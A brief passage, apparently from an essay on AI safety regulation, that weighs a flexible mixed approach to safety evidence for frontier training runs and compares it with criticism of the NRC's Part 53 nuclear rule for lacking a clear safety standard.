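This mixed approach seems the most practical for the lower steps of the ladder, where the regulator can correct a mistake. For a frontier training run, its flexibility is also a weakness, because a developer could fill a gap in the proof with tests that provide little evidence about a more capable model. A regulator would have to decide in advance which gaps tests may fill. Reactor designers already complain when regulators don't make that kind of decision. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the new nuclear rule for setting no single, transparent standard of acceptable safety, which gives applicants more freedom but less idea of what the NRC will accept.
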